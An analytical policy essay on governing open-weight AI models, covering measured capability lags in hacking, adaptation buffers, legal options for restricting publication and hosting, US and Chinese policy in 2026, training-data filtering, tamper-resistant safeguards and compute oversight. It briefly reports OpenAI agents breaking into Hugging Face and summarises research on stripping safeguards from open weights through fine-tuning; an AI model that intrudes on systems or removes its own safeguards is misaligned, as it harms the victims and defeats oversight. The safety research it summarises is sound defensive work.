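Epoch AI measured the open-weight lag directly, without separating its causes, and in May 2026 put the average at four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. That day's lag was the time since that date.

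"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. If the open-weight model's score has to be strictly higher, the average lag rises to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 (August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), so by the stricter test it was at least five months behind.

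Epoch gives two reasons why even this may understate the lag. First, open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Second, leading laboratories don't always release their best models, and Epoch can't score a model without enough public results. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but that poor-quality hosting of open models may exaggerate the gap on private tests.

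Hacking ability matters more to a hospital's security team than general ability. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far the leading open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

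The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or taking a program apart to see how it works. AISI gave each model five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. The one AISI describes in detail has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier.

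AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded company. But AISI didn't try to maximise the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The open-weight models were also cheaper. One attempt at a network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far.

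When the leading models are improving fast, a model that is a few months behind can be much less capable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* includes a newer estimate, from October 2026. On Epoch's index of hacking ability, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. This lag is at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the estimate doesn't show that the lag has grown again, but it is a reason not to assume that the lag will keep shrinking.

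All these estimates measure past lags. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leaders reached the follower's present level from how long the follower will take to reach the leaders' present level. Defenders need to know the second, which nobody can measure yet. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict when open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training centre, was more confident. He told The Washington Post, in *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test*, that a Chinese open-weight model would equal Mythos by the end of the year, which would be a lag of almost nine months.

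### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and when almost anyone can get it. Society can prepare during that period.

Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced models from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive, so a government can hope to keep track of the few developers that can afford them. But a fixed capability gets cheaper over time, which Toner compares to an imaginary nuclear bomb that needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to worry about the traces in ordinary soil. Controls would become both more intrusive and less effective.

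She therefore opposes trying to contain such capabilities indefinitely, but favours modest delay. She thinks it is valuable that developers keep their most advanced models private and that open equivalents come out months or years later. Better forecasting would also give governments more time to prepare. If tests show that models are close to helping novices make known pathogens, governments can start before any model can do it.

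Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling which systems people develop and how those systems spread gets harder as the number of developers grows. They add that such controls block beneficial uses along with harmful ones. They want governments to also reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread.

### When a few months are enough

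Whether a buffer is long enough depends on the defence:

time to spare = warning before the capability appears + open-weight lag − time needed to prepare

If forecasters give three months' warning and the lag is six months, defenders have nine months to prepare. That is enough time for a software company that needs two months to find and fix its worst flaws, but a hospital that needs 18 months to replace its old computers would finish nine months late.

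Even the software company may have trouble fixing vulnerabilities quickly enough. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* argues that since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, advanced models have made vulnerabilities faster to find but not faster to fix. Fixes also have to reach users. In an October 2026 report, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. A six-month open-weight lag doesn't help much against such attacks, because the fix itself reveals the vulnerability.

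Defenders also need to be able to use the better models while they have the advantage. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the safeguards on the leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests for help analysing the attack, according to the Manhattan Institute. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos 5 to trusted partners is one way to avoid this, but most hospitals and small companies aren't included in such releases.

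Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. Delangue's argument is more convincing for software that updates itself than for an organisation that has to find money and staff to install each new defence.

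Biological defences often take longer. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. A government might buy masks within a few months, but developing a universal flu vaccine could easily take many years. Most of this work has to start well before a dangerous model exists.

### Whether a longer delay is worth the cost

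Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions to delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most, and they would put resilience first. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a longer delay would require a government to restrict open-weight models and even hosted access to capable closed models, through licences that gave it continuing authority over releases.

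This is a good argument against relying on delay, but a weaker one against delay itself. Companies already keep their best weights private for commercial reasons, so the public gives up little for much of the present lag. It is harder to decide how much to give up for a longer one. Extending the lag from nine months to twelve would give enough time to build a defence that takes ten or eleven months. It would make no difference to a defence that takes two, and the hospital that needs 18 months would still have its computers exposed for six months, rather than nine.

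Extra time also helps little if nobody uses it, and a longer delay wouldn't by itself end governments' neglect of resilience. The delay would help more if a government were already putting money and staff into the weakest systems.

Toner admits the buffer may be too short. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no lag at all. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". She also limits her argument to people who misuse AI. Societies have long adapted to dangerous tools, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than people, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work there.

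## Restricting open-weight models before and after publication

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others no longer have to wait for that model's capabilities. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on whom the law restricts: the developer that decides to publish the weights, the sites that distribute them, the firms that host the model for others, or the private users who run it themselves.

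### The developer's decision to publish

Before publication, a government can restrict a model by ordering the one company that holds its weights not to publish them. If the company obeys, outsiders can get the weights only by theft. The NTIA's 2024 report described two versions of such an order. Both would forbid publication, and the stricter one would also forbid letting the public use the model on the developer's servers. *Recommendations*, the report's policy section, also warned that it may be impossible to remove a capability once any open-weight model has it. A ban therefore has to take effect before anyone, in any country, publishes the first open-weight model with that capability.

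The US government has a serious problem restricting open-weight models, because it can give orders to Meta or OpenAI but not to the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models in August 2026, and that most of those models were Chinese. An American ban on publication would leave the Chinese models available and remove some of the alternatives. China's government is in a much better position to impose a ban.

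A government could also allow publication under certain conditions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, with the degree of openness depending on a rigorous assessment of each model's risks. The paper's survey of developers and governments found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly, so a regulator setting these conditions would have to write much of the standard itself.

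### Sites that distribute the file

Hugging Face is an American company, so an American regulator could order it to remove a model. The NTIA listed this among the government's options. Such an order would work well against exact copies. A site can calculate a hash, a short string that identifies a file's contents, and refuse any upload whose hash matches that of a removed file.

But fine-tuning or quantising a model changes the file and therefore its hash, so the site would have to compare the weights themselves or trust uploaders' statements about a model's origin. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that by mid-2026 Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion downloads and formed the base of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face. An order to remove Qwen would have to cover those derivatives too, or people could get much the same abilities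 under another name.

Congress used distributors in this way against TikTok in 2024. The law threatened app stores and hosting companies with penalties, but not users, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. An app depends on its maker's servers and regular updates, so cutting off distribution gradually makes installed copies useless. Downloaded weights work without either, so removing a model from Hugging Face would mainly make it less convenient to find.

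### Firms that host the model for others

After publication, companies that host an open-weight model are easier to regulate than people who download it, since few customers have the hardware to run the largest models themselves. The Manhattan Institute lists Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the firms that can offer open-weight models. Stout, who opposes export controls on models, thinks firms providing access are often in the best position to detect and stop abuse.

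Sharma wrote in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (September 2026) that the Trump administration was reportedly considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The order's effect would depend on what the companies were liable for. If a host had to pay for any harm a customer did with Kimi K3, its lawyers would probably tell it to drop the model, and the order would amount to a ban. If the host were liable only for ignoring clear signs of misuse, it could keep the model and monitor its customers, much as Anthropic monitors Claude's users. This narrower rule would make just as much sense for American models.

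A ban on hosting would be expensive for customers. According to a congressional report cited by Uren, American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Some customers would switch to hosts abroad. Others might not know whether the ban applied to them, since Anysphere, the company behind the programming tool Cursor, built its proprietary model on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks what would happen to a Chinese model improved by an American start-up, or to a derivative hosted in Europe.

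Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model is published if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Large-scale hosting looks like one such chokepoint, at least for hosts within a government's reach. But a hosting ban would do little to restrict the use of a small model that fits on one gaming graphics card.

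### Private users

Congress could forbid people to download or possess a model, but police would have little chance of finding someone who runs it at home. Sharma doubts that a download ban would be lawful in the United States, and gives this as the reason every restriction Congress had enacted by September 2026 worked through government purchasing. For example, the defence bill of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

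Private companies would be more likely than individuals to obey a wider ban, because employees and auditors can see which models they run. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere explained their use of Chinese models to the investigators behind the congressional report. These companies are also among the users a government has least reason to worry about. DoorDash told the investigators it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and accepts only secure file formats.

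Few criminals could run the largest models privately. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that running one at full capacity can take equipment worth millions of dollars, so most would need a smaller model or a hosting service that doesn't ask what customers use it for.

### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders that forbid speech before it happens. Requiring a licence to publish weights would be a prior restraint if weights are speech. In the closest precedent, the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, share the source code for an encryption algorithm he developed in the 1990s and a paper describing it. Bernstein sued, and a district court held that the code and the paper were speech and that the restriction was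 unconstitutional, according to an article in Lawfare.

Programmers write source code that other programmers can read, but nobody writes weights by hand, and even specialists mostly can't tell what a given number in the file does. The *Lawfare* article concludes that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. Another *Lawfare* article takes the opposite side, and describes weights as numbers that reflect the statistical properties of the material a model learned from. Courts do protect people who publish facts and figures, so replying that weights are only numbers isn't enough. The better reply is probably that most people download weights to run them rather than to learn anything from reading them.

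Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a chatbot's answers are not well understood as one person communicating with another, but accepts that some laws on models or weights could violate the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but still recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections.

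When American law allows officials to license speech at all, it usually requires them to decide quickly, go to court if they want to refuse, and carry the burden of proof there. If the same rules applied to model weights, a regulator might have a fixed number of days to test a model before the developer could publish it. That would be a problem if a proper test takes months. But a licensing system without these protections could be struck down in the first lawsuit against it, possibly after the government had relied on it for years.

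The free-speech problem is most serious for bans on publishing or distributing weights. It is probably smaller for a rule on hosting, which regulates a commercial service, and it hardly arises when the government decides which models its own offices may use.

### American policy from 2024 to December 2026

In 2024, the NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out ever restricting them. It recommended that the government monitor particular risks, decide in advance what level of each would justify action, and compare open models with closed ones to estimate how much time remained to act. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks. Much of the debate since then has been about whether the evidence has changed.

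Kimi K3 revived the debate over restricting open-weight models in July 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese laboratories. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred banning specific models on national security grounds to banning them all. It adds that even K3 trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity benchmarks, which makes hacking a weak reason to ban it.

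Sharma writes that by September the administration was also reportedly considering putting Moonshot on the Entity List. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), an earlier plan to list several Chinese laboratories would effectively have banned American companies from using their models without a licence. This seems too strong, because the Entity List restricts what people may send to a listed company, and someone who downloads K3 from Hugging Face sends Moonshot nothing. A listing could still make it harder for American firms to work with Moonshot before a release, as several hosts did before K3's, and many companies would avoid a listed developer's models out of caution.

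Technology companies responded to these plans with open letters. On 22 July, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies warned against denying American start-ups models that their foreign competitors could still use. They cited a survey in which nearly half of responding founders used open-weight models in their products. Nvidia's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, followed two days later, also signed by Microsoft and other large companies. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*, its main request was that Washington avoid "premature restrictions on open models". OpenAI and Google signed within days, and Sharma counts well over 200 signatories by September.

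The Nvidia letter concedes that developers cannot control weights after release, and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. The concession remains in a version dated August (Microsoft, 2026). The signatories argue that prohibition is still the wrong response, because defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Nvidia and Microsoft have commercial reasons to take this position, since Nvidia sells chips for running models and Microsoft sells access to open-weight models it hosts.

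Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wanted the government to control exports of powerful chips, prevent large-scale distillation, and require safety tests of sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed. Masnick (2026) was unconvinced, replying on the site Techdirt in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". The Decoder relays a report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, which compete with the two companies' models on price.

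Amodei's position is consistent, but a compulsory test affects open and closed models differently. If a hosted model fails, its developer can add a classifier or limit who uses it, but a developer that wants to publish the weights would have to retrain the model or keep them private. A testing requirement therefore bans publication of any model that fails, and how much Amodei's position differs in practice from support for selective bans depends on how many models would fail.

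In November 2026, Republicans on two House committees published the report that Uren discusses. They warned of growing dependence on Chinese models and recommended that the United States build up its own supply of open-weight models, tighten chip controls and act against distillation. Uren likes the idea of building up an American supply but finds the report vague about what Chinese models might do to the firms that use them. The Manhattan Institute has a more specific plan for increasing that supply. Laboratories would get the antitrust exemption they want, so that they could cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

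The report describes Chinese models as widely used across the American economy, so there was evidently no general ban. Selective bans and liability for hosts were still only reported plans. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes chip exports as the main AI issue in the negotiations over the year-end defence bill. It also reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, to expand the reporting of safety incidents. Neither chip export rules nor incident reporting would by itself determine whether a developer may publish weights.

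### Chinese policy and the October 2026 draft

Webster argues that China's government could stop its companies from releasing weights whenever it wanted to, so officials must have considered DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable risks. On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", and some observers took this as a promise that the releases would continue. Webster points out that Xi also called for security and controllability in the same speech, and thinks Beijing had not yet decided how to balance these with openness.

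Signs of this indecision appeared before the speech. Nine days earlier, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about curbing foreign access to their most advanced models (CNAS, 2026). The options went as far as barring public release. In August, the Jamestown Foundation expected a tiered system in which developers could release basic models freely, would need a security review to release leading ones, and would have to keep the most sensitive ones in China.

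Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a clampdown. China already checks the identity of people who go online and monitors the big platforms, so a dissident with a private model would still struggle to reach many people unnoticed. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely reason.

On 16 October, China's Commerce Ministry and science ministry published draft export controls covering 23 AI technologies. According to a law firm's summary, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), exporters would need a licence for the weights, source code or architecture of any model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would need a licence. The draft would also prohibit some exports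 outright, such as certain tools for generating malicious code.

The first two tests use fixed thresholds, which will become outdated as smaller models become more capable. The top-ten test avoids this because it is set relative to the leading models, but a developer may not know until shortly before release whether its model is covered.

How a restricted model leaves China matters as much as what it can do:

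| Way of reaching foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| An app or API | No licence |
| Deployment on infrastructure abroad | Licence, possibly automatic for a Chinese company's own data centre |
| Licensing unpublished weights to a foreign company | Licence |
| Publishing the weights | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Sharing weights that are already public | No licence |

The Chinese draft restricts the movement of weights but leaves hosted access alone. The American order against Anthropic in June did almost the reverse, restricting foreigners' use of hosted models. The Chinese approach fits the technology better, because a company can still cut off access to a model that it only hosts.

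*The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes the automatic licence for publication as "immediate approval upon filing". The developer still has to file, which tells the ministry what is about to leave the country, and the ministry could later stop making approval automatic. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft similarly, saying that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply but is making clear that it can.

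Part of the system is already in force. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they transfer listed technologies to foreign owners or license them for use abroad. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, applies this duty to licences for model weights and warns companies not to rely yet on the draft's exemptions. It isn't clear whether publishing weights under an open licence requires registration, and Akin describes the scope of registration as unsettled. The public consultation closed on 15 November, but on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the licensing rules as a proposal.

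China's proposed export controls weaken the claim that no single state can control publication. China can't recall the Qwen or Kimi models that people have already downloaded, but it could block the release of most of the strongest new open-weight models. In *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, Shivam points to Indian businesses that would face uncertainty about future releases. Sharma similarly argues that countries that have built on Chinese models depend more on the next version than on the weights they already have. If Beijing and Washington both restricted publication, they could considerably delay new capabilities in open-weight models, though developers elsewhere would have more reason to fill the gap.

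### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer can also try to publish a model that lacks the dangerous ability, so that every copy lacks it. Ordinary refusal training doesn't achieve this, because people who have the weights can undo it.

Refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves the dangerous knowledge in it, whereas data filtering removes dangerous material before training so that the model never learns it. To test filtering, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch in *Deep Ignorance*, removing text related to biological threats from the training data for some of them. A search for suspicious terms, which took little compute, selected documents for closer inspection, and a classifier then decided which to remove. The filtered models did badly on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge,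 with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had mostly failed within a few dozen steps. But 300 million tokens is only 0.03% of a trillion-token training run, so the experiment doesn't show that filtering would withstand someone with a much larger budget and enough relevant text.

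O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, for example by a search tool. Filtering is therefore most useful against people who don't know what to look for, and would hinder a trained biologist with a good library much less.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar experiment, described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reported that filtering cut a model's accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% relative to chance, without significant harm to its other abilities. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and guessing would score 25%:

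(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so it had little dangerous knowledge for filtering to remove. A leading model has far more knowledge and can infer more of the filtered material from the data that remains. Neither experiment shows how well filtering would work on a model of that size.

Filtering training data also works better against some dangers than others. A developer can leave out papers on making a pathogen more transmissible without making a general-purpose assistant much worse. But hacking draws on the same knowledge of programming and networks that customers pay for, so a developer could hardly filter out that knowledge and still sell a good coding model.

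### Making models resist modification

Another approach is to train the model to resist later changes. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues repeatedly simulated an attacker fine-tuning the model to restore a dangerous ability, then adjusted the original weights to make the attack less effective. They reported that the resulting safeguards survived far more fine-tuning than earlier ones had.

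In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues (2024) re-examined claims that such safeguards are durable and found that small changes to how they ran the attacks could make the safeguards fail. It is common in security research for a defence to do well against the attacks its designers thought of and badly against others. This matters more for open-weight models because the developer can't correct them after release.

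A cautious developer should therefore assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and test what the model can do without them. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company trained the model to maximize its capabilities in biology and hacking, as a well-equipped attacker might. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models.

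This test is a much better basis for deciding whether to publish a model than a test of whether the finished model refuses dangerous requests. But its results can go out of date in a way that results for a hosted model don't. OpenAI could use only the methods and tools available in August 2025, while the people who downloaded gpt-oss can keep trying better ones.

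## Overseeing the creation of models through chips and data centres

Modifying a downloaded model usually takes only a few rented chips, but making a leading model from scratch takes tens of thousands, in a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town. This difference is the basis of the main reply to the claim that no state can contain the creation of models. Weights can be copied anywhere once they exist, but the hardware that produces them is large and expensive, and only a few companies can make it.

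*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) expects governments to regulate the deployment of AI models, but argues that this is unlikely to be enough. Running one copy of a model takes relatively little compute, so a regulator would struggle to find every machine that runs one, and thieves and hostile states won't follow the rules. Even a small deployment can do great harm, for example if a model designs a pathogen and someone passes the design on. The paper concludes that governments must also oversee development, and that compute is the easiest part of development to monitor.

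### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues argue for overseeing AI development through compute because regulators can detect it, measure it and keep people from using it, and because a few suppliers control most of it. They also rate trained models on these four properties.

| Property | Compute | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium |
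| Quantifiability | High | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | High |

Large clusters of AI chips are detectable mainly because they use so much power. A standard system with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws 10.2 kW, so a cluster of 20,000 chips, such as one Amazon had announced when Sastry and colleagues' paper came out, draws about 25 MW before cooling. They cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres had a capacity above roughly 100 MW in 2023. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites Epoch AI's tracking of data centres by satellite and through the power grid, and says that nobody can hide one big enough to train the most advanced models.

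A regulator who finds a data centre still may not know what its computers are doing, though. Most large data centres hold general-purpose machines, and satellite images can't show whether a hall of AI chips is training a model or recommending films. A government might also build underground, at greater cost. Even so, a regulator has a far better chance of finding a large cluster than of finding a copy of the weights, which could be on any disk.

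Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect it. Two customers also can't use the same processing capacity at the same time. If a hacker breaks into a cluster, the owner can remove the hacker and regain the whole cluster, but a hacker who has copied the weights keeps them. The "medium" rating for trained models seems to average closed weights, which a developer can keep from almost everyone, with published weights, which it can't keep from anyone.

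Compute is also easy to measure, since inspectors can count chips and look up their speed:

training operations = chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. If we reasonably assume that a training run achieves 40% of that, 20,000 chips do 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and need about 145 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. A regulator who knows how many chips a developer has can therefore estimate what the developer could train in a year.

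Trained models get a low rating because the size of a weights file, which anyone can measure exactly, is a poor guide to what the model can do, and because nobody can count the copies.

The supply of chips is very concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote, but it may not keep that share. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* cites JPMorgan's estimate that Nvidia has 39% of the leading AI developers' agreements for future computing, down from over 80% in 2023–2025. This decline makes Nvidia less useful as a checkpoint, but it matters less for TSMC and ASML because competing designs mostly need the same factories and tools.

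Trained models also get a "high" for concentration, since only a few companies make the best ones. But this lasts only until publication.

### Reporting large training runs

Regulators can use a compute threshold to decide which developers to ask about their work. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate the safety of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, including by having people try to make the models misbehave. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order was issued in October 2023 and revoked in January 2025.

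Unusually, the American order required developers to notify the government of training they were planning or had already begun. Before that, officials typically learned of a new model when the public did. Companies also had to report any cluster in a single data centre that could theoretically do more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s. At full speed, a cluster of that size would take 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, to reach 10²⁶ operations. A cluster half that size would take about 23 days and would not have had to be reported, but the developer would still have had to report the training run.

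Counting operations is an imprecise way to measure how dangerous a model is, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. It works better for deciding who must report and run tests than for deciding which models to ban. A regulator that collects these reports also needs good security, because a list of every company's training plans would be very useful to a spy.

### Identity checks by cloud companies

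Most AI developers rent their chips. Outside China, most of the data centres that can train large models belong to a few cloud companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In 2023 Egan and Heim proposed that these companies follow "know your customer" rules like those for banks, an idea that Sastry and colleagues take up. Before renting out a large amount of compute, the cloud company would check who the customer is. It would then record how much compute the customer uses and report any use above a threshold to the regulator.

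A regulator could also attach conditions. For example, a developer planning a large deployment might have to submit audit results before it could rent the chips, and the provider could cut off a customer that broke the rules. Sastry and colleagues don't want providers to decide who meets the conditions, because providers earn money from every customer they accept.

These checks don't cover companies that own their chips, such as Google and Meta, which would have to report directly. The checks also raise privacy problems. Counting a customer's chip-hours reveals fairly little, but the cloud company may have to look more closely at the work to distinguish a training run from a weather simulation. Customers rent chips on the understanding that the company won't steal their secrets.

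### Tracking exported chips

The United States has banned sales of the most important AI chips to Chinese organisations since October 2022, though the details have changed several times. In 2026 the Trump administration allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case, but not of its newer Blackwell chips.

Many chips seem to have got through anyway. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports a claim by Senator Mike Rounds's office that at least eight Chinese networks have made smuggling deals of over $100 million each. These figures come from prosecutors and from politicians who want tougher laws, but if they are even roughly right,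 smugglers are evading the controls on a large scale. Investigators can still trace smuggled servers through invoices and shipping records, which often don't exist for a copied file.

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to secure advanced chips in a way that shows whether someone has diverted them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three possible methods: inspecting facilities, having companies attest to where their chips are, and making the chips signal their location.

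Location signals can work by timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key so that no other machine can reply for it. Since no signal travels faster than light:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 300,000 km/s × 0.01 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km of the server. A smuggler could delay the answer, but that would only make the chip seem farther away.

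The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In November, Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, though he had nothing in writing. A few weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track the location of its chips for government audits, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. That makes it hard to keep calling tracking infeasible, although customers may be able to fool software that runs on their own machines.

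The bill may turn out milder than its supporters suggest. The version that a House committee approved by 42 votes to 0 in March did not require companies to build in tracking technology or a remote off-switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). It gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose requirements and allowed periodic audits as one method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that companies can move incriminating equipment if they know when the auditors are coming, which is why nuclear inspectors arrive at short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sensible.

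### Chinese companies renting chips abroad

Tracking a chip's location doesn't show who is using it remotely. Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* relays a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, got access to about 2,300 banned Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia, in a deal worth around $100 million. The Indonesian operator reportedly bought the chips only after it had found its Chinese customer.

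For several years, it appeared to be legal for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips that they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a 2023 rule prohibited exports of these chips to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but didn't expressly mention renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of the chips.

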